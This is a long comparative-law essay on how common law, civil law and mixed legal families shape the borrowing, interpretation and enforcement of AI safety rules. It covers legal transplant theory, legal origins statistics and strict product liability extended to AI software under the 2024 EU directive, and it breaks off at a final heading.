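# How legal families shape the spread and interpretation of AI safety rules

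## Legal families and the ways rules pass between them

A legal family is a group of legal systems with common roots. Comparative lawyers usually distinguish two large ones. The common law derives from English court decisions. The civil law derives from Roman law and the codes that European states enacted from the early nineteenth century onwards. A few countries, such as South Africa, have mixed systems that combine elements of both. Most countries outside Europe acquired their legal family through colonisation or by copying a European code, and that family still shapes how their lawyers train and where their judges look first for an answer.

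Courts and legislatures in every legal family are deciding what the makers and users of artificial intelligence owe to the people their systems affect. An AI safety rule is any legal duty meant to prevent or repair harm from AI systems. It may be an old rule applied to a new product, such as a manufacturer's liability for defects, or a new rule, such as a duty on the developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks. Some of these rules began in one country and then appeared in another. Legal family may help explain which rules a country adopts, how its courts read them and whether anyone enforces them. Lawyers have debated for half a century whether it has these effects in older fields of law.

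### What a judge may treat as law

A common law judge has two main sources of law: legislation and the earlier decisions of higher courts. A decision of a higher court in the same hierarchy is a binding precedent, which the judge must follow even if it seems wrong, unless the facts of the new case differ in a way that matters. The judge may also follow a persuasive precedent, such as a judgment from another country, if its reasoning is convincing. Because decisions are themselves law, a court can establish a duty that no legislature has enacted. In 1932, for example, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the consumer of its product, though no statute imposed one.

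A civil law judge starts from legislation, usually a code. A judgment formally interprets the code and settles the dispute between the parties. The French civil code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. But many code articles are broad, which gives judges room in applying them. Under French law, anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it, and a court can apply that rule to an untested AI system even though the rule predates software.

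The civil law family has several branches, which matter for AI because different countries inherited different ones. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) contrasts the French codes of 1804 to 1811, written in language that lay people could follow, with the German civil code of 1900, a technical system that scholars compiled from Roman principles. Latin America mostly belongs to the French branch. Japan drew mainly on German law and later imposed its own codes on Korea. The Scandinavian countries form a smaller group, with much statute law but no major codification.

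The families also differ in how judges traditionally read a statute. English judges treated an act of parliament as an insertion into judge-made law, so they read its words closely and left whatever it did not cover to case law. Civil law judges treat a code as a system. They read each article in light of its purpose and the articles around it, and may extend it by analogy to a situation the drafters missed. The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand, in *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 article, describes civil law argument as centripetal because it always returns to the enacted text, and the common law as centrifugal because its lawyers use earlier decisions as material for new ones.

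Both descriptions need correcting for modern countries. Common law countries legislate heavily. Statutes have become more important in England since the mid-nineteenth century, and after 1857 the British administration in India codified contract, the sale of goods, partnership and court procedure along English lines. The distinctive feature of common law is still that a higher court's reading of a statute binds the courts below it. Civil law courts follow settled case law, and a lower court that departs from a consistent line of supreme court decisions can expect a reversal.

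Civil law judges can also make rules on a large scale. In *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, Graziadei (2006) describes how French courts developed a comprehensive system of strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for harm caused by things in a person's custody. They did so on what he calls the "unlikely textual basis" of one article of the civil code. Courts in Italy and the Netherlands did nothing of the kind, although they belonged to the same legal family and their codes were largely translations of the French one. Courts outside France often kept closer to the letter of the code than French courts did.

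Mixed legal systems, such as those of Scotland, Louisiana, Quebec, Puerto Rico, the Philippines, Israel and South Africa, combine civil and common law. According to Graziadei, the foundations of their private law often come from the civil law, and their constitutional and public law, including courts and procedure, from the Anglo-American tradition. Where this is so, a claim for damages after an AI accident would start from civil law concepts, while a company's challenge to a regulator's order would start from common law ones.

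### Four routes for one duty

An invented case shows how a rule can pass between legal families. A hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. Nobody has tested the system on children, and it ranks a seriously ill child near the bottom. The rule is that anyone who deploys an AI system must first test it on the kinds of people it will affect.

Suppose the child's parents sue in Australia and an appeal court holds that the hospital was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, because it skipped the test. A Canadian court with a similar case finds the reasoning convincing and adopts it. This route, called citation of a foreign judgment, needs no legislature, and the Canadian decision can then bind lower courts in Canada. It depends on someone suing, and it is easiest between courts that share legal concepts, because a judge who already applies negligence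 can apply the Australian reasoning directly. A French judge could read the judgment with interest but would have to base the decision on the civil code.

Suppose Australia writes the duty into a statute and the legislature of a country with a civil code copies the section. This is a legal transplant, the movement of a rule or body of law from one system into another. *Terminology Matters* (Ferreri and DiMatteo, 2020) describes transplants ranging from a whole tradition, as when English law went to the United States, through a national code, as when Turkey adopted the Swiss one, to a single concept or word. In the hospital case, the copying country receives the word "test" without the Australian judgments that established how much testing is enough for hospitals, so its own courts must decide.

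A model law is a text that an international or expert body drafts for legislatures to enact, with or without changes. A committee might, for example, write an article on testing AI systems and offer it to every government. Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, a model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. It also has no donor country whose courts have already interpreted it. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, and UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, have long drafted model laws for private and commercial law.

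Market pressure can also spread rules, through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. If the European Union required the test, a supplier might run it once and sell the same tested system everywhere, because a second, untested version would save little. This is the de facto effect, which changes products abroad without changing any law there. In the de jure effect, other legislatures adopt the EU rule, which makes it a kind of transplant. GovAI's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written before the EU AI Act became law, tentatively forecast both effects for parts of the Act, with the de facto effect especially likely among large US technology companies with systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

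Legal borrowing is seldom a one-way transfer from one identifiable country to another, though the legal theorist William Twining objects that the usual picture assumes it is. The history of the Torrens system of land registration, which Graziadei recounts, supports his objection. The system is named after an Irish emigrant to South Australia who claimed to have invented it. The bill he carried through was largely the work of a German immigrant, Ulrich Hübbe, who had modelled it on the registers of the Hanseatic cities. French colonial governments later introduced versions in Tunisia, Madagascar and Morocco, though most of France itself had a very different system. A German practice had thus reached territories under French rule through a common law colony. Similar wording in two AI statutes is therefore weak evidence about which legislature copied which.

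Graziadei also examines why countries borrow law, focusing on force, the prestige of the legal model and the hope of better economic performance. None of these depends on legal family, though a country's legal family may still determine which foreign laws its legislators can read without help.

### Whether a rule survives the journey

The Scottish legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that most legal change is borrowing and that borrowing is easy, rejecting the belief that a society's laws grow out of its own conditions. One of his examples is a set of rules on the property of married couples that passed from the Visigoths to the Iberian peninsula, from Spain to California, and from California to other western states. In his account, lawyers need authority for what they propose, and a foreign rule provides it more readily than a newly invented one. He even thought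 that drafting one basic code of private law for the whole Western world would be relatively easy. On this view, a well-drafted duty to test AI systems should work in Santiago as it does in Sydney, despite the legal families' different habits of thought.

Legrand argues that such transfers are impossible, because a rule consists of words and a meaning, and only the words can move. Interpreters supply the meaning, based on what their education and culture have taught them to expect of a legal text. In his notation, a rule with words *a* and meaning *x* in one country becomes a rule with words *a* and meaning *y* in another, which is a different rule. His example is the 1982 English case *O'Reilly v Mackman*, in which the House of Lords required people with public law complaints to use a special procedure instead of an ordinary action. The distinction between public and private law had become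 important in France, where judges conducted inquisitorial proceedings and had administrative expertise. England had neither, which led to long uncertainty about which cases belonged to public law and which to private law.

Watson's and Legrand's positions are closer than they sound. Watson replied that he had long accepted that a transplanted rule is not the same as it was in its original system. He added that even within one country, a ban on cocaine means different things to a dealer, a casual user and a police officer. Legrand, when he argued that Roman rules on sale had become different rules in France and Prussia, admitted that his claim went beyond what had been shown empirically. Much of their disagreement is about whether to count texts or applications. Watson's evidence of borrowing is overwhelming for texts, but studying applications requires looking at what courts and officials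 do.

Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, argues that a foreign rule irritates the law that receives it, rather than simply taking root or being expelled. Local lawyers have to rebuild the rule's meaning, and in doing so they change the law around it. His test case is good faith, a principle of continental contract law that entered British law through a European directive on unfair consumer terms. A few years earlier, the House of Lords had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Teubner expected British courts to give the term a new meaning, because British lawyers think differently and British firms do business differently from German ones. He therefore expected the attempt to unify European contract law to create new differences.

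He presented this as a guess about the future, and it is the hardest of the three claims to refute because almost any reaction in the receiving country would fit it. His objections to the other two are stronger. Legrand cannot easily explain the many quick and smooth transfers among Western countries, and Watson pays too little attention to the outside pressures that lead lawyers to look for foreign rules. His argument implies that a country that copies a duty to test AI systems may find that the duty changes its own ideas of fault or official supervision.

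### The transplant effect

Berkowitz and colleagues tested part of the dispute statistically. They classed ten of 49 countries as origins because these had developed their formal legal order largely from within. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. Eleven of these counted as receptive, either because they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or because their population already knew its basic principles. Japan met the first condition because it had studied several foreign models and left room for local custom in its codes. Australia and Canada met the second because settlers brought English law with them. The remaining 28 were unreceptive. Colombia, one of these, copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It dropped a rule requiring state approval for new corporations and restored it decades later, when most other countries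 had relaxed theirs, and the records contain no reason for either change.

The outcome variable was "legality", an index of how well legal institutions work, built from survey ratings for 1980 to 1995 of the judiciary, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts. The researchers estimated the effects of the transplant process and legal family together, controlling for membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Unreceptive transplants scored about 3.0 points lower than otherwise similar countries, or 70 percent of a standard deviation. Countries in the French family scored 2.1 points lower, or 48 percent of a standard deviation. Receptive transplants were statistically indistinguishable from origin countries. The transplant effect is this tendency of borrowed law to work poorly where it was neither adapted to local conditions nor familiar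 to those who must apply it.

The result held when the researchers reclassified doubtful countries, including Mexico, Spain and the United States. With a different index for 1997 and 1998, the penalty for unreceptive transplants rose to 87 percent of a standard deviation, while the effect of belonging to the French legal family shrank to 35 percent and became less statistically significant. Legal family therefore had a smaller and less reliable effect than how a country received its law.

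There are still reasons for caution. The sample is small, and classifying each country requires interpreting its legal history. The study classes Singapore and Hong Kong as unreceptive, though their commercial courts are highly regarded. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21, so the regression had few cases to separate the effect of transplantation from the effect of whatever OECD membership is a proxy for. Most importantly, the study covers the reception of entire legal orders, mostly more than a century ago, and applying it to a single modern statute is an analogy.

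The receptive list includes Japan, Chile, Ireland and Canada, and the unreceptive list includes South Korea, Brazil, Colombia, Peru and South Africa. If the old pattern still held, copied AI rules would work better in Chile than in Peru, although both belong to the French branch of the civil law. South Korea is a harder case, because its institutions have changed so much since the Japanese codes arrived. The researchers advised reformers to borrow from a country with a similar legal heritage, or to spend heavily on legal information and training before adopting the law.

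### Two questions for every rule

Two questions sort the evidence in any particular case. Is the duty judge-made or codified, and has it been enforced?

A judge-made duty comes from court decisions, and a codified duty is written in a statute, code or binding regulation. The two are hardest to tell apart in civil law countries, where every judgment cites a text. If a court derives a duty to test AI systems from a general article on fault, the duty to test is judge-made, because no legislator wrote it. If a statute explicitly requires the test, the duty is codified, even if judges later decide how much testing is enough. If a country's legal family determines the form of its AI rules, judge-made duties should appear mostly in common law countries and codified duties mostly in civil law countries.

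Enforcement means that a court has applied the duty to a party, or that a regulator has used its powers against someone who broke it. A statute in force, a new agency or published guidance is not enough. A lack of enforcement is ambiguous, since the statute may be new, the regulator may lack staff, or firms may be complying. The transplant effect is relevant to this second question. So is Legrand's argument, because a borrowed word has no settled local meaning until somebody applies it. Both questions can miss the de facto Brussels effect. A hospital in a country with no duty to test may still use a system that its supplier tested for the European market, but if the test proves inadequate, the child's parents will have no such duty to rely on.

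## Whether legal family predicts what the law says

Berkowitz and colleagues measured how well legal institutions work. Other researchers have compared the laws themselves to see whether countries in the same family tend to have similar rules. They have mainly studied company, property and competition law, and their findings differ by field.

### Investor protection and its recoding

In *Law and Finance* (1998), the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny scored countries on how well their laws protect investors. One score, the antidirector rights index, gave a country a point for each of six rules that protect shareholders against directors, such as a right to vote by mail. Common law countries scored higher on average than civil law countries. The economists argued that better protection led to larger financial markets.

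Their work began what is now called the legal origins literature, which usually compares the common law with each branch of the civil law. Researchers have reported differences in the rules for starting a business, labour law, military conscription and court procedure. The approach is attractive because colonial powers imposed a legal family on most countries, so those countries' later laws cannot be the reason they belong to it.

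Researchers have found it harder to explain why a legal family should affect the content of rules. Early explanations relied on traditional features of the common law, such as independent judges, juries and case law. But most of the reported differences are in statutes, which judges and juries do not write. Juries are also a weak explanation because civil courts outside the United States no longer use them and England did not generally pass them on to its colonies. In 2008 La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer offered a broader explanation, in which legal family is a "style of social control of economic life". On this view, common law countries tend to support private markets, while civil law countries tend to carry out state policies. This idea is so broad that it is hard to test.

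For *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), the legal scholar Holger Spamann rechecked the index against the statutes of 46 countries and had to correct the scores of 33. The correlation between the corrected and original scores was only .53. By then, researchers had used the index in more than a hundred articles. In the working paper *'Law and Finance' Revisited* (2008), Spamann reported that with the corrected scores, common law countries no longer protected shareholders better than civil law countries, and the index no longer predicted the size of stock markets.

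Spamann kept the original definitions and only applied them more consistently, with help from local lawyers. Djankov and others, including three of the four original economists, later revised the definitions, and some of the results held under the new ones. Spamann objected in an earlier discussion paper on the index that the rules behind these surviving results raised severe problems of endogeneity, meaning that the rules might be a product of the outcomes they were supposed to explain.

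Anyone who compares AI laws faces a worse version of the same coding problem. Nearly three-quarters of the countries needed corrections in a field with published statutes and a settled vocabulary, and AI law does not have these everywhere. One researcher may count a voluntary guideline or a pending bill as regulation while another leaves it out. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, describes the term "AI regulation" as conceptually ambiguous.

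### Legal family or colonial power

Even with accurate data, legal family is hard to separate from colonial history. Britain gave its colonies the common law and France gave its colonies the civil law, so comparing the two families also means comparing two empires. Klerman, Mahoney and colleagues (2011) show in *Legal Origin or Colonial History?* that these colonies differed in more than their law. In 1960, average life expectancy was about 46 years in former French colonies and about 54 in former British ones, although income per head was similar. The former French colonies also had fewer children in primary school.

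The researchers used two groups of countries in which legal family and colonizer do not match. Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain also imposed versions of French civil law, so their former colonies belong to the same legal family as France's but had different colonizers. Eleven former British colonies, including South Africa and Sri Lanka, have mixed systems because an earlier colonizer had already introduced civil law. If legal family determined economic growth, the first group should resemble the former French colonies, and the second should lag behind the pure common law countries.

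Between 1960 and 2007, former French colonies grew by an average of 0.95 percent a year and former British colonies by 2.30 percent. The former colonies of the other civil law powers did not differ significantly from the British ones in growth, and the mixed systems grew slightly faster than the pure common law countries. When countries were grouped by legal family alone, the gap between common law and French civil law was small enough to be due to chance. Education and life expectancy in 1960 accounted for the differences in growth, while judicial independence and the acceptance of case law had no apparent influence.

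These findings concern growth. Results for other outcomes, such as corruption and the length of court proceedings, were mixed and mostly not statistically significant. Klerman and colleagues also acknowledge that Britain may have acquired places with better prospects, which would make British rule look more beneficial than it was.

*Colonial Experiences and Contemporary Laws* (Chang, Chilton and colleagues, 2024) applied the same comparison to the content of law and found that countries with a shared colonial past have more similar laws today. Sharing a colonizer had roughly twice the effect of sharing a legal origin. The laws of Chile and Peru should therefore resemble each other more than either country's laws resemble Senegal's, though all three countries have laws of the French type.

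### Property law and antitrust law

*Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?* (2021), the most useful study for AI, compared an old field of law with a young one. Anu Bradford, Yun-chien Chang, Adam Chilton and Nuno Garoupa examined property law and antitrust law, the American name for competition law, in 91 countries. Countries tend to adopt property law soon after they establish a modern legal system, while most antitrust laws date from after 1990.

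Earlier researchers, including La Porta and his co-authors, added up a country's rules into an index. Two countries can have the same score on an index without sharing a single rule, for example if each has a different three of the six rules. Bradford and colleagues avoided this by comparing countries rule by rule, using 170 variables for property law and 91 for antitrust law. Both data sets came from projects unrelated to legal origins, so any coding errors were less likely to favour one legal family.

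The method has three steps, and Albania and Vietnam illustrate the first. The researchers compared the two countries' property codings and found that 121 of the 170 (71 percent) matched. Because any two countries will agree on many points by chance, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the codings, which was .45. Two countries that answered 170 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree on about 85 and have a correlation near zero, while two countries with identical law would have a correlation of 1.

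Second, the researchers made the same calculation for all 4,095 possible pairs of the 91 countries, producing one correlation for property law and another for antitrust law for each pair. Third, they ran regressions to see whether pairs with the same legal origin had higher correlations than other pairs.

In the preferred model, a shared legal origin raised the property correlation by .09 and the antitrust correlation by .01. If yes and no answers are about equally common, an extra .09 means the same answer on roughly eight more of the 170 property questions, and an extra .01 means the same answer on less than one more of the 91 antitrust questions. The property effect was modest but held across a range of models. Antitrust law had no clear association with legal origin.

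Bradford and colleagues suggest that other influences on antitrust law outweighed both legal origin and colonial history. A country drafting its first competition law in the 1990s could copy a leading regulator whatever its legal family, and the European Union, the World Bank and the OECD were urging countries to adopt what they regarded as best practice. The researchers call their evidence for this explanation suggestive.

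Only 13 of the study's 91 countries have common law origins, so just 78 pairs, fewer than two percent of the total, consist of two common law countries. The estimated effect of a shared origin therefore rests mostly on pairs of civil law countries. The 4,095 pairs are also not independent, since each country appears in 90 of them. The antitrust data end in 2010, so they cannot show whether countries later adapted their copied laws along family lines.

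Property and antitrust differ in kind as well as age. Property is private law, the field in which comparative lawyers first drew the boundaries between families, while antitrust is largely a matter for regulators. Comparing only these two fields cannot show whether legal family matters less in antitrust because the field is young or because it is regulatory. The distinction makes no difference for a general AI statute, one that covers AI across sectors, because such a statute is both young and regulatory. But a new statute on compensation for harm caused by AI would be young private law, so legal family would matter less there if age is the explanation, but not if regulation is.

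### Copying within a family

Many countries were still copying company law from within their own legal family decades after independence, which seems at first to contradict the antitrust result. Spamann (2009), in *Contemporary Legal Transplants*, looked for visible foreign influence in the company law of 32 countries outside the leading Western economies. He recorded which cases and statutes the main textbooks cited, where the textbook writers had studied, and which foreign models the drafters of statutes had used.

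He found no use of sources from outside the common law world in the nine common law countries he sampled. Kenya's Companies Act of 1962 was copied mostly word for word from the British act of 1948, and Kenyan textbooks cited only English cases. Singapore's 1967 act was identical to Malaysia's 1965 act, which came from an act of the Australian state of Victoria that was itself based on the British act. Singapore also took its securities law almost word for word from Australia, and one cross-reference pointed to the wrong paragraph because nobody had changed the number. When New Zealand abandoned the British model in 1993, it turned to Ontario and the United States, which are also common law jurisdictions.

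French-speaking Africa looked to France in much the same way. Latin American countries and countries at the edges of the traditional families drew on a mixture of sources. Japan rewrote its company law under American occupation on the model of a 1933 Illinois statute because the American officials in charge were Illinois attorneys. The leading American, French and German textbooks, by contrast, did not refer to foreign law.

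In Spamann's explanation, lawyers copy laws they can read and already understand, often from the country where they studied. If the leading countries differ for their own reasons, such as politics, their followers will reproduce some of those differences. This would produce the pattern the economists found even without any deep difference between common law and civil law. Spamann concedes that the available data can hardly separate his theory from explanations based on the nature of each family, because both predict similar laws within families.

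He also argues that copying English models will not make Ghana's legal system the same as England's, but will make it more like England's than Senegal's is. The transplant effect is compatible with this, since a copied text can still work badly.

The findings on company law and antitrust can plausibly be reconciled by looking at what legislatures started with. Colonial governments had left colonies with company statutes, and a legislature that amends a British act will naturally look at what Britain has done since. Most countries had no competition statute to amend, so they could choose a model more freely. Most legislatures writing a first AI statute have the same freedom.

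### Which foreign judgments courts cite

Courts also borrow, and researchers can count their citations to foreign courts. Gelter and Siems (2013), in *Language, Legal Origins, and Culture before the Courts*, studied the highest courts of ten European countries. They searched 636,172 decisions from 2000 to 2007 and found 1,430 citations to courts in the other nine countries, or about one for every 445 decisions. In more than half of these citations, Irish judges cited English courts or Austrian judges cited German ones.

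Either legal family or language could explain those two relationships, since Ireland and England share the common law and English, while Austria and Germany share a branch of the civil law and German. Gelter and Siems used regression analysis to separate the two explanations. They found that knowledge of the cited court's language mattered more than legal tradition. Legal tradition still had an effect, as did the cited country's population, its level of corruption, and cultural and political factors.

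Siems later extended the work to the 28 countries that belonged to the European Union before Britain left. *A Network Analysis of Judicial Cross-Citations in Europe* (2022) covers 2,967 citations between their supreme courts for private law from 2000 to 2018. Because courts publish very different numbers of decisions, he measured the share of each court's decisions that cited each foreign court. The Irish court cited British judgments in 28 percent of its decisions, and the Austrian court cited German judgments in 5.8 percent. For most other pairs, the share was below 1 percent.

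His regressions compared each pair of countries on legal family, former colonial ties, length of common EU membership, language, culture, wealth and population. Observations in a citation network depend on one another, so he tested each result against thousands of random rearrangements of the data. A shared native language and the ability to read the other country's language had the strongest effects, followed by a former colonial tie. Legal family had no significant effect, whether he divided countries into common law and civil law or into finer branches.

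This is weaker evidence against legal family than it may appear. Siems counted only the United Kingdom, Ireland, Cyprus and Malta as common law countries, and Malta is debatable because its civil code is similar to the French one. The colonial effect came mainly from Cypriot, Irish and Maltese citations of British courts. Because he placed all three countries in the same family as Britain, the colonial variable captured some of what a family variable would have picked up. Siems also warns that a non-significant result does not prove there is no effect, and that decades of EU harmonization may have narrowed the gap between Europe's legal families.

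Evidence from elsewhere is consistent with a larger role for the common law as a network. Siems cites Ng and Jacobson's finding that courts in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore cite foreign common law cases in more than 60 percent of reported opinions. American federal courts rarely cite foreign cases. The highest courts of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also cite few foreign cases, mainly from the United States and Germany. Legal family cannot explain why they choose the United States.

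### Expectations for AI law

Nobody appears to have run a regression like Bradford and colleagues' on AI statutes. The closest attempt, a forum post titled *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, tested whether public attention predicts AI regulation. It did not include legal family, and its results were inconclusive.

A proper test would first have to deal with the European Union, whose AI Act applies in 27 member states, 24 of them civil law countries under Siems's classification. In a study of country pairs, those 27 states would supply 351 pairs with the same statute, and an effect of EU membership could easily be mistaken for an effect of civil law. Treating the Union as a single lawmaker would avoid the problem but leave few enacted statutes to compare.

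The antitrust result is the best available guide to general AI statutes, which are also recent and draw on a few dominant models. It suggests that countries that follow the same model will have similar AI statutes, and that a shared legal family will add little. The first descriptive studies fit this. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Kenya and Nigeria, which have common law systems, have drafted comprehensive bills with mandatory duties, and so have Brazil and Chile, which have civil codes. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* groups Canada with the EU and Brazil, because all three regulate both particular uses of AI and the technology itself, and groups China with the United States. Neither study statistically tests the effect of legal family. The mapping study also raises, but does not settle, a rival explanation that countries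 with less of an AI industry may regulate more ambitiously.

By contrast, the property result suggests that a country's legal family should matter more when its courts apply older rules on fault or defective products to AI systems, because those rules took shape within that family. Even so, an effect of eight codings in 170 suggests that countries in the same family will often disagree.

The broad theory of La Porta and his co-authors predicts that if common law countries prefer to support private markets, their AI rules will leave more to contracts and to lawsuits after harm, while civil law countries will require precautions in advance. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills do not fit this prediction, though they may never become law.

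Spamann's work on copying helps predict where drafters will look first. Drafters in Nairobi or Lagos would normally begin with British or other Commonwealth texts, and those in Dakar with French ones. If the usual source country has not enacted an AI statute, drafters must look elsewhere, and the theory no longer predicts which model they will choose.

Language is a better guide than legal family to which foreign court decisions will influence a court. An early German judgment on AI liability is more likely to influence Austrian courts than French ones, although all three are civil law countries. A judgment in English has more potential readers on every continent. Machine translation could reduce this advantage if language matters only because judges cannot read foreign decisions. Siems suggests that a shared language may also be a sign of cultural closeness, which better translation would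 do little to change.

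## Strict liability for defective products and its extension to software

The evidence on property law suggests that legal family should matter most where courts apply older rules to AI. Strict product liability, which holds manufacturers liable for defects however careful they were, is a good test of this because its spread is well documented. American judges established the rule in the 1960s, the European Community adopted it in a directive in 1985, and legislatures on three other continents then enacted versions of it. A new EU directive extends it to software, including AI systems, from 9 December 2026.

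### From a Californian court to a European directive

William Greenman was using his Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, to make a chalice when the wood flew out and seriously injured his forehead. Expert witnesses blamed inadequate screws, and a jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer. The manufacturer appealed, relying on a section of the California Civil Code that required buyers to notify the seller of a broken warranty within a reasonable time. Greenman had waited ten and a half months.

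Writing for the Supreme Court of California in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), Justice Roger Traynor held that this rule made sense between buyer and seller but not for an injured consumer who had never dealt with the manufacturer. He added that Greenman did not need a warranty. He only had to prove that a defect he did not know about had injured him while he was using the machine as intended. The purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of such injuries instead of people "powerless to protect themselves". The manufacturer had relied on a code, but Traynor drew his rule from earlier decisions about bottles, a vaccine, hair dye and cars, most of which had stretched the idea of a warranty to reach the same result.

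In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, restated the rule as section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A restatement has no legal force, but courts in most states adopted this one, so it worked somewhat like a model law for judges. Section 402A added a condition that the defect must make the product "unreasonably dangerous". In 1972 a unanimous California court, in an opinion by Justice Sullivan, held that plaintiffs need not meet this condition. The case concerned a bakery driver thrown through his windscreen by sliding bread trays.

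European judges had been moving in the same direction. French courts had made people strictly liable for harm caused by things in their custody, as Graziadei describes, and in 1968 the German Federal Court of Justice required the maker of a contaminated poultry vaccine to prove that it had not been careless. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, added political pressure for legislation. The 1985 directive required each member state to make producers liable without fault. A product was defective if it lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect. The injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

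The directive also gave producers a development risk defence, which applies if they can show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states could omit this defence. On most other points their laws could be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive, and in 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled that French law favoured claimants more than the directive allowed.

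### Statutes on three other continents

Brazil, Australia, Japan and South Korea enacted product liability statutes between 1990 and 2000. Australia was the only common law country among them, and its parliament followed the European directive instead of waiting for its courts to adopt strict liability as California's had. The following table compares the rules as enacted and includes one later Korean amendment.

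| Law | When a product is defective | Undiscoverable risks | Who proves the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 402A, 1965 | It is unreasonably dangerous to the user | No general defence, but an exception for some unavoidably unsafe products, such as certain drugs | Claimant |
| EU directive, 1985 | It lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect | Defence, which states may omit | Claimant |
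| Brazil, 1990 | It lacks the safety a consumer can legitimately expect | No defence listed | Supplier must disprove it |
| Australia, 1992 | It lacks the safety people generally are entitled to expect | Defence | Claimant |
| Japan, 1994 | It lacks the safety it ordinarily should provide | Defence | Claimant |
| South Korea, 2000 | Separate definitions for faults in manufacture, design and warnings | Defence, which a maker loses if it later learns of the risk and does nothing | Claimant, with a presumption since 2018 |

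The definition of a defect changed least. Four of the five statutory texts use some form of the European test of expected safety, and South Korea uses a version of it for defects that fall outside its main categories, which resemble American ones.

The rules on proof changed more, largely because of local courts. South Korea's Supreme Court eased the claimant's burden in cases such as one in 2000 about an exploding television, and the legislature later codified the approach. A court now presumes a defect if the harm occurred during normal use, came from something within the manufacturer's exclusive control, and would not ordinarily happen without a defect. In Brazil, the highest court for non-constitutional matters held in 2020 that a drug maker was liable for a side effect unknown when it sold the drug. Civil law judges were thus developing a statutory rule that had originated with common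 law judges.

The laws that copied the 1985 directive also differ on software. Brazil's code covers intangible goods, and Australia has listed computer software among goods since 2011. The Japanese and Korean acts, like the directive, were written for movable things, so they are hard to apply to software supplied without a device.

### The 2024 directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) establishes that software counts as a product in EU law. According to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024), it covers stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems. Free and open-source software falls outside it unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation from the German medical device industry, notes that the mere content of digital files,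 such as an e-book, is still not a product. The Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021, when it held that a health column's wrong advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes did not make the newspaper defective.

Under the old rules, a producer could escape liability by showing that a defect had probably arisen after the product was put into circulation. The new directive removes this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026), a Dutch consumer guide, explains that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a necessary security update. Whether science could have discovered a defect is also judged over the whole period of the manufacturer's control, so the supplier of an AI system that changes every month cannot rely on what was known at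 launch.

The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not disclose it, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

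### A missed tumour under three laws

Suppose a hospital uses cloud software to read chest scans. The supplier advertises that the software finds 95 of every 100 tumours. After an update, it finds only 80 of every 100 on scans from one older type of scanner. It marks a patient's scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and doctors find the tumour a year later, when it is harder to treat.

The miss alone is weak evidence of a defect, because software that works as advertised misses five tumours in 100. The patient needs the supplier's test results for the older scanner. Even with these, causation is still uncertain. Out of 100 such patients, the updated version misses 20 tumours. If the earlier version would have missed five of those 20, the update accounts for the other 15, so the chance that it caused this patient's missed diagnosis is 15 in 20, or 75 percent.

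Under the 1985 directive, the supplier could first deny that cloud software was a product. It could then argue that the defect arose with the update, after it had put the software into circulation. The directive gave the patient no right to the test results. The 75 percent figure might also be too low in Germany, where a judge must normally be practically certain about causation, while a common law court requires only that causation be more likely than not.

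The 2024 directive treats the software as a product and also covers the update. The patient can ask the court to order disclosure of the test results, and if the supplier refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the results show the drop in performance, the court can also presume that it caused the missed tumour, because that is a typical consequence. The presumption helps a German patient more than an Irish one, because it replaces a standard of proof that is harder to meet in Germany. Both would still have to show that earlier treatment would have helped. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the right to claim normally expires after ten years, or after 25 if the injury emerges slowly.

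In California, the patient would first need to persuade the court that software is a product, a point on which American courts have disagreed. Pre-trial discovery lets the patient's lawyers demand the test results and question the supplier's engineers. Under a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, a claimant who shows that a product's design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A 75 percent chance satisfies the ordinary standard of proof. Federal law could still block the claim if the tool went through the government's most demanding approval process for medical devices, but most AI imaging tools have come to market through a lighter one. In all three systems, the patient could also sue the radiologist for negligence.

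### Which member states are ready

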